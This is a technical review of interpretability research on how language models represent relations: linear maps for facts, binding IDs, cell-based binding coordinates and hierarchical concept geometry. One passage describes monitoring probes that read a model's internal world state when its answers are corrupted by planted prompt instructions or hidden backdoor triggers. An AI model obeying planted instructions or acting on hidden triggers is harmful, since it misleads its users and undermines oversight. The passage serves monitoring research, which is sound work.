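This suggests that much of the apparent difference between relations comes from the subjects' activations. If the activation for France already makes "Paris" prominent, a linear map can easily extract it. Parents are not prominent in this way. When the model wrote freely about people, it mentioned the father in 11% of cases and the mother in 10%, whereas when it wrote about cities, it mentioned the country in 96%.

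Prominence is only part of the explanation, though. The map for capitals reached 87.5% although the capital appeared in only 29% of the free texts about countries. The map for fathers reached 7.5%, 38 percentage points below what the ranking predicted, and the map for mothers fell 30 points short. Rohweder and colleagues attribute these shortfalls to the number of possible answers, because there are hundreds and hardly any repeat. Maps for relations with few answers did better than predicted. The map from people to their universities was one of these, but for 54 of the 91 people the model's first token was just "University".

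### When a better method might find a map

A low faithfulness score could mean that no affine map exists, or only that eight averaged Jacobians are a poor way to find it. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, approach this with a definition that does not depend on how one estimates the map. Take a text $s$, a question $q$ about it and a set of possible answers. The model is linear for that question if there are fixed weights $w_y$ and constants $b_y$, one of each per answer $y$, such that for every text

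$$p(y \mid s, q) = \frac{\exp\bigl(w_y \cdot h(s) + b_y\bigr)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\bigl(w_{y'} \cdot h(s) + b_{y'}\bigr)}$$

The left side is the probability the model gives to $y$ among the listed answers after reading the text and the question. On the right, $h(s)$ is the model's activation after reading the text alone. The definition is stricter than faithfulness because all the probabilities must match, not just the top answer. The answers don't have to be true. The definition also has a trivial solution when the model gives the same probabilities whatever the text, so Valer and colleagues check for that separately.

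They trained probe weights to match the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B gave for four properties of sentences: language, tense, truth, and whether the sentence expresses an opinion. The F1 score, which measures agreement between probe and model from 0 to 1, was around 0.9 or higher for tense and truth in both models. For language it was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. Llama recognised opinions no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer, but the probe still reproduced its mostly unreliable answers with a score of 0.88.

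The Jacobian method came close to these scores only for truth. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the Jacobian method needed a different prompt, under which the models sometimes gave nearly the same answer to everything. It still shows that a Jacobian estimate can miss linear structure. This finding may not apply to parents, since the largest set of answers in these tests was 20 languages.

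### A theory of why answers would be linear

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that a one-layer transformer can store facts in the vectors of their subjects. In their construction, the vector for Miles Davis consists of blocks, one encoding "trumpet" for the relation "plays", another encoding his birthplace, and so on. The feed-forward part only has to select the block for the relation in the question. On a common view, the feed-forward weights instead act as a lookup table, whose size has to grow with the number of subjects times the number of relations.

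For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, vectors of length $6R\log N + 1$ are enough, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions. The total number of parameters is about the same as for a lookup table, since every subject needs a vector, but the computation uses far fewer of them. Reading out one block is a linear operation. If trained models stored facts like this, each relation would have a linear map from subject to answer.

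Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations. Given enough dimensions, one linear map per relation recovered nearly all the answers from the subjects' vectors. When they fixed the vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the network, the same readout did no better than chance. In another test, they froze a trained network, invented new facts, and rewrote the subjects' vectors to encode them. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so its feed-forward part had learned to select answers rather than memorise them.

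When networks had too few dimensions, about four out of five of their errors were answers that were right for the subject but belonged to another relation. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern from a lookup table.

Under this theory, chains of relations such as "the mother of the wife of x" are hard to answer in one pass, because a vector with one block per relation covers only a single step. To answer $k$ steps at once from the starting vector, the model would need either a block for each of the $R^k$ possible chains of $R$ relations or a large lookup table in its weights. With the twelve relations of Hinton's family trees, there are 1,728 three-step chains. So in this account, a good linear map for "has mother" does not provide one for "has grandmother". If the model writes down the intermediate answer, however, it can look up the wife's vector and read her mother from it.

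Ravfogel and colleagues then tested five pretrained models for linear encoding, and report finding it where they say the 2023 work had reported none. The disagreement concerns the map's target. Hernandez and colleagues mapped to the model's last activation, while Ravfogel and colleagues mapped straight to the answer's row in the output matrix, the vector the model uses to score that token. They also trained their probes on far more facts per relation. For questions about people, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.69 at the best layer (it would be 1 if the right answer always came first and 0.5 if it always came second). On a separate benchmark built from Wikipedia, the right answer came first in 53 to 55% of cases, three to four times the rate achieved by always guessing the most common answer.

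These results can both be right. The trained probes show that the answer is decodable from the subject's activation. The Jacobian method tests whether the model's own computation of the answer from that activation is close to affine, which is a stricter requirement. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is correlational, whereas they ran interventions on their small networks.

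### One map for several relations

If a matrix encodes "city in country", it should work for that relation and fail on others. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They trained their maps on correct answers instead of taking them from Jacobians. They also expanded the 2023 data to 79 relations so that more of them would overlap in meaning.

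Most maps did best on their own relation, but many also worked on others. Relations whose answers are countries formed one group with largely interchangeable maps, even though their subjects were as different as landmarks and languages. Three relations about the stereotypical gender of occupations, university degrees and character traits formed another group, and the occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "the country that goes with this", rather than encode particular relations. The gender example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores were around 65% and there are only two possible answers. Some overlaps were due to coincidences in spelling. For example, the map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, many of which begin with the same token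 as the adjective.

The shared content also makes the maps compressible. For GPT-J, 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a structure that shares its components among all the relations, and it outperformed the separate maps with fewer than one million numbers. On facts held back from training, a shared structure for the larger set of relations was right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer. It could produce a working map for a new relation only if the training set contained a near equivalent, except in arithmetic, where it reached 96% accuracy on new relations after training on ones such as "plus 6" and "times 9".

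This account fits the maps' failure on parents. A landmark shares its country with many other things, but hardly any two people in the data have the same father, so there is no broad property to extract. The account also weakens the case for treating a successful map as the model's representation of a relation. A good map from cities to countries may show only that a city's activation contains a country, not that the model represents the city as part of that country.

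### What a fit reveals about the computation

An affine map can fit even if the model never stores or applies $W$, because ordinary attention could produce such a fit. Apart from normalisation, the values that attention copies are linear functions of activations. If the last token attends to the subject's name about equally strongly whoever the person is, the information it receives will be close to a linear function of the subject's activation. Later feed-forward layers can then distort this near-linear relationship by an amount that depends on the relation being recalled.

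The dependence on layers is compatible with this picture. For the sports that athletes play, the maps of Hernandez and colleagues worked from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but their faithfulness dropped sharply at later layers. This drop did not occur when the sport came directly after the name in the prompt, without the words "plays the sport of". Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later activations on a name are used to predict the next word, and that the model discards other facts about the person at that point. By then, the model would already have copied the needed information to the last token.

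The edits are the best evidence that the maps reflect how the model works. For the relations that Hernandez and colleagues examined layer by layer, adding the vector computed from the inverted map changed the answer about as often as replacing the whole activation with another subject's. The later layers must therefore be sensitive to the directions that the map identifies. This evidence covers only relations with good maps, so it doesn't explain how a model recalls facts that lack one, such as who someone's father is.

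Even an accurate map describes only one way the model can reach an answer. Hernandez and colleagues also gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time. The model's top answer was the true one in only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When they applied the relation's map to the activation on the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54% of cases and among the first three in 71%. The stored fact could often still be decoded from the subject's activation, even though the model took its answer from the prompt.

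## Binding names to facts stated in the prompt, from 2023

After reading "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok.", a model needs some record of which city goes with which person, since either city would make sense for either person. It has no stored fact about where Alice or Bob lives. A fixed map for "lives in" could not supply the answer, because the activation on "Alice" is the same whether the next words put her in Paris or in Lima.

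*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that a model links entities in a prompt by giving them a shared label, called a binding ID. If the prompt says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Bangkok, the model would give Alice and Paris one binding ID, in effect "pair 0", and give Bob and Bangkok another, "pair 1". When a question mentions Bob, the model would retrieve the city whose binding ID matches his. Because "Alice" comes before "Paris", the activation on "Paris" could instead include the information that Alice lives there, which would be a less abstract record.

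### Swapping activations between prompts

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used sentences like "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and asked for the city, so the model, LLaMA-30B, also had to recall the country's capital. The experiment is easier to follow if the sentences name the cities.

Suppose a second prompt reads "Clara lives in Oslo. David lives in Rome." The researcher replaces the activations on "Paris" in the first prompt with those on "Oslo" at every layer, leaving everything else computed from the first prompt unchanged. If the activations on "Oslo" carry a tag for Clara, nothing connects them to Alice. If they carry only the city and the label "pair 0", the model should place Alice in Oslo and leave Bob in Bangkok.

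The results matched the binding-ID prediction. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the person and the place, the model associated the new person with the new place. When they asked about the person they had removed, the model spread its probability about evenly over the candidate answers.

These swaps don't rule out that the model pairs people with cities by position, because "Oslo" takes over the position of "Paris". LLaMA models use position only when attention compares a query with a key, so Feng and Steinhardt could change where an activation appeared to be without changing the activation itself. They gradually moved the two people until they had exchanged positions. If the model paired by position, this would have exchanged their homes too, but the answers hardly changed. Moving the places had a small effect, which favoured whichever place came later, regardless of the person in the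 question. They treat this as a general bias and correct for it when they calculate accuracy.

### Two people, two cities and one vector

The simplest way to attach a label is to add a vector. The four activations would then be

$$h_{\text{Alice}} = n_{\text{Alice}} + p_0, \quad h_{\text{Paris}} = c_{\text{Paris}} + q_0, \quad h_{\text{Bob}} = n_{\text{Bob}} + p_1, \quad h_{\text{Bangkok}} = c_{\text{Bangkok}} + q_1$$

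where $n$ stands for the name and $c$ for the city. Alice and Paris share the ID 0, but they need not share a vector, since the model may mark people with $p_0$ and cities with $q_0$.

No experiment of this kind can isolate $q_0$, because every city in a prompt has some ID. The difference between two IDs is measurable, though. Averaged over many prompts, the activations on the second city minus those on the first give $\Delta = q_1 - q_0$, because the cities themselves cancel out. Adding $\Delta$ to Paris and subtracting it from Bangkok exchanges their labels:

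$$h_{\text{Paris}} + \Delta = c_{\text{Paris}} + q_1, \qquad h_{\text{Bangkok}} - \Delta = c_{\text{Bangkok}} + q_0$$

Paris now has the same ID as Bob, so the model should place Bob there. Exchanging the people's labels should have the same effect, and doing both should restore the original answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the differences from 500 samples and measured how often the model still gave the answer that the prompt stated:

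| Edit | IDs of Alice, Bob | IDs of Paris, Bangkok | Predicted home of Alice | Original answer kept (first person, second person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Paris | 99%, 100% |
| Exchange the places' IDs | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Bangkok | 0%, 3% |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Bangkok | 0%, 1% |
| Exchange both | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Paris | 97%, 99% |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher. The edit changes only the part of the activation that is supposed to hold the ID, and almost all the answers reverse, which is strong evidence for the additive form.

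The model could also reason from the exchanged pairs. In a harder task, LLaMA-65B was given additional facts, such as which colour the person living in Paris likes, and had to name the colour Alice likes. It answered 73–79% of these questions correctly. Exchanging either set of IDs alone reduced accuracy to 24–28%, and exchanging both brought it back to 71–77%.

### How general binding IDs are

Binding IDs do not seem to be a fixed list of labels. Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between two pairs' IDs in LLaMA-13B and then added new vectors, each a weighted sum of measured differences. The model could again tell the pairs apart if the two new IDs were far enough from each other. When they were close together, accuracy was near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

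The vectors also transfer between tasks. With three people and three countries, removing the IDs reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). Adding back ID differences measured on the same task raised it to 88%. Differences measured on other kinds of sentences also raised it, to 87% for sentences that named all the people before all the countries, 80% for sentences about which fruit people like, and 71% for sentences about coloured shapes. The edits worked better in larger models of both families tested, LLaMA and Pythia.

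A multiple-choice task was the one exception, and the tag account fits it better. The prompt listed "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" as options for classifying the film review that followed. In a second prompt, the letters were swapped. Feng and Steinhardt copied over only the activations on the end of each option word and on the space after it. The option words and their order were the same in both prompts, so their binding IDs should have been the same and the copying should have had no effect. But the answers switched almost completely to the second prompt's letters, so the activation on an option must have contained its letter. This test used Tulu-13B because LLaMA-30B could not do the task, so the exception may depend on the model as well as on the format.

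### Order as the label

A binding ID could plausibly encode a pair's position in the order of pairs. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for this encoding in prompts that begin "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and continue for seven boxes. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to the activations on the box's letter in the question, "Box Z contains the". In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lay in order from first to seventh along one direction.

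Pushing the activation for Box Z along this direction changed the answer. One step gave "stone" and two steps gave "map", the contents of the second and third boxes. Three steps gave "map" again, although the fourth box held a coat, and four steps gave the correct "string". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed-size step can stay within a range or jump over one. On average, across six relations with 1,000 prompts each, an object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps matching its place.

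The order of the boxes is different from their position in the text. Adding filler such as "I see that" to the start of the prompt moves every box later but doesn't change their order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler, which agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's position test.

However, two items can have matching order without being related, so the direction does not record the relation itself. Dai and colleagues wrote some prompts that named the same boxes and objects without putting one in the other, for instance by saying that the coffee and Box Z "are scattered around". The order values of each box and its neighbouring object still correlated strongly, only slightly less than before. The model can still use order to look up what a box contains.

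Order also becomes less dependable as the number of pairs grows. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. They found that retrieval by position works well for items near the beginning or end of a prompt but becomes diffuse in the middle. The models supplemented it with a lexical cue, which finds an item through the word paired with it, and a reflexive cue, which points directly to the item. Both gave a sharper signal than order. Feng and Steinhardt used two or three pairs, so almost all of their items came first or last, and their nearly perfect reversals may not carry over to long lists.

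### Reading propositions from activations

If a name and an attribute carry matching labels, a researcher should be able to determine who has which attribute without querying the model. An ordinary probe cannot do this by itself, because it can detect that a token means "nurse" but cannot identify which of two people in a prompt is the nurse.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, probe each token for its content, such as the name Greg or the job of nurse, and then use a binding subspace to decide which items belong together. The output is a proposition such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The probes can only produce propositions from a fixed list of relations and attributes. Feng and colleagues trained them on simple template sentences, but they also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish.

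In the more important tests, the model's answer contradicted the prompt. Feng and colleagues produced such answers with instructions planted in the prompt, hidden triggers that cause a model to misbehave, and gender stereotypes. In all three settings, the decoded propositions still matched the prompt.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, describe the stereotype test. A prompt places a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then gives the gender of the person living in each country. When the stated genders followed the stereotype, asking the model directly gave the right answer every time. When they went against it, accuracy fell to about 56%, while the propositional probes still got about 83% right. (Dai and colleagues estimated these figures from a chart.)

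Here the stated fact is decodable, although the answer follows associations from training. The reverse happened when GPT-J read that the capital of England is Oslo. Its answer followed the prompt, but the stored fact was often decodable. In both cases the model computed information that its answer did not reflect. Feng and colleagues suggest that models often represent the prompt faithfully and go wrong later, when they turn this representation into an answer. The probes support the claim that the representation is faithful, but they cannot show where the later computation fails.

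### A cell for each subject and relation

A binding ID marks two items as belonging together but does not specify how they are related. That is enough when a prompt contains only one relation, because the question states the relation. But if Brad's wife is Ava and his son is Jack, one label shared by all three cannot distinguish the wife from the son.

Feng and Steinhardt tested sentences that join three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". When they held one term constant and swapped the IDs of the other two, the answers reversed almost perfectly. But every sentence used the same relations, so the experiment could not show how a model distinguishes between several relations involving the same person.

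The 2026 study by Dai and colleagues addresses this by giving each object two coordinates, one for its subject and one for its relation. Their prompts describe three subjects with four relations each, which makes twelve cells. One prompt about people contains these facts:

| | 1: spouse | 2: child | 3: teacher | 4: boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: Brad** | Ava | Jack | Paul | Rob |
| **2: Gary** | Kim | Joe | Fred | Leo |
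| **3: Mike** | Tara | Tom | Lee | Jake |

Joe is in cell (2, 2), as the child of the second person. The other four domains cover cities, jobs, objects and countries. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the facts as short stories, 1,000 per domain, to vary the wording.

They fitted a partial least squares regression to the activations on the twelve objects at layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. This method finds a few directions in the activations that vary together with the labels. Two to five directions in the 4,096-dimensional activation space were enough to predict both coordinates almost perfectly. The objects formed a rough grid when plotted along the top two, with subjects separated in one direction and relations in another.

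Dai and colleagues tested whether the models use this grid by asking questions that do not name the relation, in the form "given like Brad to Jack, Gary to". The model has to infer from the example that the question is about children. They propose that the model takes the relation coordinate from "Jack" and the subject coordinate from "Gary", combines them at the last token, and retrieves the object in the matching cell, which is Joe.

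The relation coordinate can then be edited by itself. If $W$ is the matrix that projects activations onto the subspace, and $h_2$ and $h_3$ are activations with relation coordinates 2 and 3, the edit is

$$s = \text{mean}(W h_3 - W h_2), \qquad h^* = h + \alpha W^{\top} s$$

with $\alpha$ setting its strength. Applied to "Jack", it should turn the question from children to teachers and the answer from Joe to Fred. Edits of this kind lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the predicted one in all five domains and both models. Shifting the subject coordinate on the queried name had the corresponding effect, as did shifting either coordinate at the last token. Dai and colleagues report these effects as changes in scores, which leaves open how often the model's top answer changed.

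They also edited the objects in the story itself, moving their activations to 10,000 points across the plane of the top two directions. An object's score was highest in a region around its own cell and declined smoothly with distance. Some cells overlapped, including the one for the third person's spouse in Qwen3-8B, so two dimensions are not always enough to separate them. Larger disturbances within the subspace sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbances in a random subspace had little effect.

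What the relation coordinate represents is less clear. Dai and colleagues number the relations by order of first mention. When they shuffled the relations of the second and third subjects, a probe trained on the original stories still accounted for around 80% of the variation in the coordinates, so the coordinate depends on which relation it is and not just on word order. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar positions in the subspace, so the coordinate seems to encode some of the relation's meaning. The cells may not be evenly spaced, because the regression could predict the labels 1, 3, 9 and 27 nearly as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

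The grid's location varies across domains. In a shorter version of the paper, Dai and colleagues report that a probe from one domain typically accounted for 45 to 80% of the variation in another. In the full version, they improve on this by adding a vector that corrects for the difference between the domains. However, they compute a separate correction for each cell, so one has to know an object's cell before choosing its correction, and they acknowledge that the vector may contain part of the coordinates. These probe results are weaker evidence for a shared code than Feng and Steinhardt's transfer results, in which the model had to use the transferred vectors to answer.

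On the stereotype test, a probe for the subject coordinate was right 95% of the time when the prompt followed the stereotype and 94% when it did not. It outperformed the propositional probes, but its task was easier because it only had to choose between two people and had trained on the same sentence template with different words. On real documents, the coordinates were easiest to recover from texts that resembled the training documents.

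The main gap for hierarchies is that each name in these stories is either a subject or an object. Dai and colleagues leave open how a model assigns coordinates when an entity changes from one to the other, as Beth does in "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Beth would occupy a cell in Alice's row and also have her own row, and the model would have to connect the two to identify Carol's grandmother. Qin and colleagues study this case with "mosaic experiments", which extend the binding-ID swaps to linked family relations.

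## Concept hierarchies learned in training, from 2024

A language model learns from its training text that dogs are mammals and that mammals are animals. The work on affine maps for recalled facts covered one such step, from an object to its broader class, and treated it like any other relation. Since 2024, researchers have asked whether the levels of such a hierarchy form a regular geometric pattern.

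### A vector for "animal"

Earlier work mostly found concept directions from contrasting pairs such as "man" and "woman", but "animal" has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start instead from what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to the model's final activation should make animal words more probable without changing the relative odds of "dog" and "robin". If it made "dog" more probable relative to "robin", the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

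Since a word's score is the dot product of the final activation with the word's row in the output matrix, adding a vector $\ell$ to the activation changes the score of word $y$ by the dot product of $\ell$ with the word's vector $g(y)$. To meet the requirement, this change must be the same for every animal word and the same for every other word. With a suitable origin and length, the vector for a concept $w$ then satisfies

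$$\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases}\lVert \ell_w\rVert^2 & \text{if } y \text{ is a } w\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $g(y)$ is a transformed version of the word's row. Angles between the raw rows mean little, because stretching the space can change them without changing any score. Park and colleagues subtract the average row and rescale the space so that the word vectors vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. In earlier work, the same group argued that concepts a model can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to, should be at right angles in such a space.

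Three dimensions are enough for a small example:

| Concepts | Vector | Words | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (1, 0, 0) | dog | (1, 1, 1) |
| mammal | (1, 1, 0) | cat | (1, 1, −1) |
| bird | (1, −1, 0) | robin | (1, −1, 1) |
| | | stone | (0, 0, 1) |

The animal vector has a dot product of 1 with "dog", "cat" and "robin", and 0 with "stone". The mammal vector has a dot product of 2 with "dog" and "cat", and 0 with "robin" and "stone". Adding the animal vector to the activation raises the scores of all three animals by 1, which multiplies their odds against "stone" by about 2.7 and doesn't affect the odds among them.

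The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), at right angles to the animal vector. This holds more generally. Every mammal word has the same dot product with the animal vector, $\lVert \ell_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2$, and so does any average of mammal words. If the mammal vector is such an average, as it is here for "dog" and "cat", then

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = \lVert \ell_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2 - \lVert \ell_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2 = 0$$

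Park and colleagues prove the result differently. The difference between the two vectors only affects which animals are probable, and the animal vector must not affect that.

The vector for a lower concept is thus its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. The steps from animal to mammal and from animal to bird point in opposite directions, so "kind of" is not a fixed offset. Siblings therefore stay apart, and the transitivity of the relation does not force the whole hierarchy onto one point. The geometry also preserves the direction of the relation, because projecting the mammal vector onto the animal vector gives the whole animal vector, whereas the reverse projection gives only half of the mammal vector.

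The vectors for sibling concepts also form a characteristic shape, called a simplex. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along it could not make fish more probable without changing the odds between mammals and birds. So the three must form a triangle, and four siblings must form a tetrahedron.

### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on the output matrix of Gemma-2B, which has a vector of 2,048 numbers for each of about 256,000 tokens. From WordNet they took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words by looking for a direction along which those words have nearly equal values, well away from zero.

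The theory predicts a value of 1 for members of a concept and 0 for everything else. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, the average for the held-out words fell to about 0, so the vectors capture something that the words of a concept share.

In a steering test, adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors changed the score gap between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average. It changed the gap between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so many individual pairs moved noticeably. This is weaker evidence than most steering experiments provide, because the change depends only on the output matrix, not on any prompt, and because Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from all the words, including the ones they tested.

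To test the hierarchy, they measured the cosine of the angle between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. The cosines were close to 0, meaning the angles were close to right angles, for both nouns and verbs, and also in LLaMA-3-8B. Without the whitening, the cosines were not close to 0, so the right angles depend on the choice of inner product.

### The high-dimension objection

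Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these results are trivial. Whitening makes word vectors closer to orthogonal. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all its word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any made-up hierarchy would then pass the same test.

They illustrate this with six tokens, a to f. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a by itself a "lant". In whitened coordinates the blegg vector is the average of its three tokens, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of the blegg vector with the step from blegg to lant is ⅓ − ⅓ = 0, just as for animal and mammal. (Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as a sum, which would give −2, but the argument works with the average.)

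Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be orthogonal. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02 for $n = 2048$.

Golechha and colleagues then ran Park and colleagues' code on cases where it should have found nothing. Words for joy came out orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect the vectors of opposites to point in opposing directions. Categories of random objects produced similar right angles and simplices, and so did an untrained, random output matrix.

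This objection is convincing for the simplices. A few vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost never lie on a common line or plane, so nearly any set of categories forms a simplex.

The right angle between a parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors is harder to explain by chance. If the two concept vectors were random and equal in length, they would be orthogonal, and the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference would be about −0.71. A cosine of 0 requires the child's vector to equal the parent's plus a component orthogonal to it. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random concept as a control, and the cosines were far from 0.

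Shared words are a more serious alternative explanation, because a parent's word list contains all of its child's words. The blegg example relies on this overlap. Park and colleagues found that shuffled word vectors also gave cosines near 0 when they estimated every concept from its full list. They therefore drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that a parent's sample no longer contained every word in its child's. The real vectors still gave values near 0, while the shuffled ones dropped to about −0.2, roughly nine times the size of the typical cosine between random vectors. Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird also have similar vectors in the real matrix, but their vectors are nearly orthogonal after shuffling.

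The controls show that the geometry partly reflects meaning. Golechha and colleagues also object that a space in which joy and sadness look unrelated is poorly suited to studying opposites, and the controls do not address this objection.

### The same pattern from word counts

The geometry could reflect meaning without the model having any special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near one another. Relative to how common the words are, two words co-occur more often when fewer steps separate them in WordNet. For a small tree of organisms, the strength of association at distance $d$ is roughly

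$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

This gives 0.57 for bird and animal, one step apart, 0.17 for bird and fish, and 0.01 for bird and flower.

Older word-vector methods such as word2vec in effect extract the main patterns, or eigenvectors, from a table of such associations. In a symmetrical tree, the first pattern gives every word the same sign. The next gives animals one sign and plants the other, and later patterns separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Broad contrasts come first because more words contribute to them. With the curve above, the contrast between animals and plants has an eigenvalue of 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the contrast between birds and fish.

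Nava and Wyart found this order from coarse to fine in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's output matrix, using many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. They also repeated the parent-and-child test on vectors built from the fitted curve alone. The steps from parent to child were again nearly at right angles to the parents, while shuffled parents gave clearly different results.

The pattern depends on which concept is the parent, so it is not just a by-product of high dimensions. But word counts are enough to produce it, so it is poor evidence that a model handles hierarchies in any special way. The theory applies directly only to word2vec-style vectors. Nava and Wyart left ambiguous words out of the analysis and do not explain what a transformer computes between its first and last layers.

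### Maps between levels

Output vectors exist only for single tokens, so "Babe Ruth" has none, and Park and colleagues' whitening works only at the final layer. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, study the intermediate layers. They use the Jacobian maps and inverted maps from the work on recalled facts, and estimate a separate one for each level of each hierarchy. For example, they use different maps for the steps from Osaka to Japan, from Japan to Eastern Asia, and from Eastern Asia to Asia. They call the resulting set of concept directions Linear Hierarchical Encoding.

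The hierarchies cover five domains: locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms. Each item has exactly one parent. Sakata and colleagues kept only the facts that a model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 25,037 of the 27,971 places at the lowest level, but only 1,959 of the 4,464 research topics.

They also tested the maps on branches of the tree that they had not used to estimate them. In the location domain, the maps come from eight examples per level in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test covers Asia and Africa. They classify Osaka as Chanin and colleagues classified cities, by choosing the country whose concept direction has the largest dot product with Osaka's activation. An ordinary probe cannot identify a country it was not trained on, so they gave the support vector machine used for comparison some of the test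 data. The inverted maps still did better in every domain, as these results for Llama 3.1 8B show:

| Domain | Accuracy, maps | Accuracy, probe | Causality, maps | Causality, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

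Causality is again the share of edits that succeed. Sakata and colleagues use the same lenient criterion as Chanin and colleagues, so an edit meant to move Paris from "part of France" to "part of Germany" succeeds if Germany becomes more probable than France. Edits changed the model's sport for Hank Aaron from baseball to soccer, but failed to change LeBron James's from basketball to tennis.

The four models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. On the examples that all four knew, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.98, but causality for research topics was only 0.12 to 0.19. Qwen3 14B, the largest model, also had low causality for organisms (0.12) and persons (0.25). Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind its predictions may not be linear.

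Another explanation is the prompt format, which seems to account for much of the weakness. The main experiments used multiple-choice prompts that listed possible parents. When Sakata and colleagues tried plain sentences of the form "Osaka is part of", causality measured on each model's own set of known facts rose from 0.17–0.33 to 0.34–0.60 for research topics, and from 0.28 to 0.78 for persons in Qwen3 14B.

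### Different subspaces, similar shapes

As in the earlier work, Sakata and colleagues inverted only the strongest directions of each map. Scores peaked when they used about 150 to 250 directions, in models whose activations have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. The information about parents is therefore concentrated in a small part of the activation space. This range is the best setting for this method, averaged over domains, and does not give the exact number of dimensions a hierarchy occupies.

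These subspaces differ between domains. When Sakata and colleagues estimated a map in one domain and applied it in another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. The input directions to which the maps respond most strongly also overlapped less between domains than within them. The transferred maps evidently capture features that correlate with an item's parent, but mostly not the features the model uses to name that parent.

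The arrangement of concepts within each subspace looks more alike across domains. In plots of the concept directions, locations cluster by continent, and within a continent the main differences often correspond to depth in the hierarchy. Organisms show a similar pattern. To compare these shapes without matching individual items, Sakata and colleagues grew a ball around each point and recorded the sizes at which clusters merge and loops appear or vanish. The distance between these records averaged 1.88 for two hierarchical domains and 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text.

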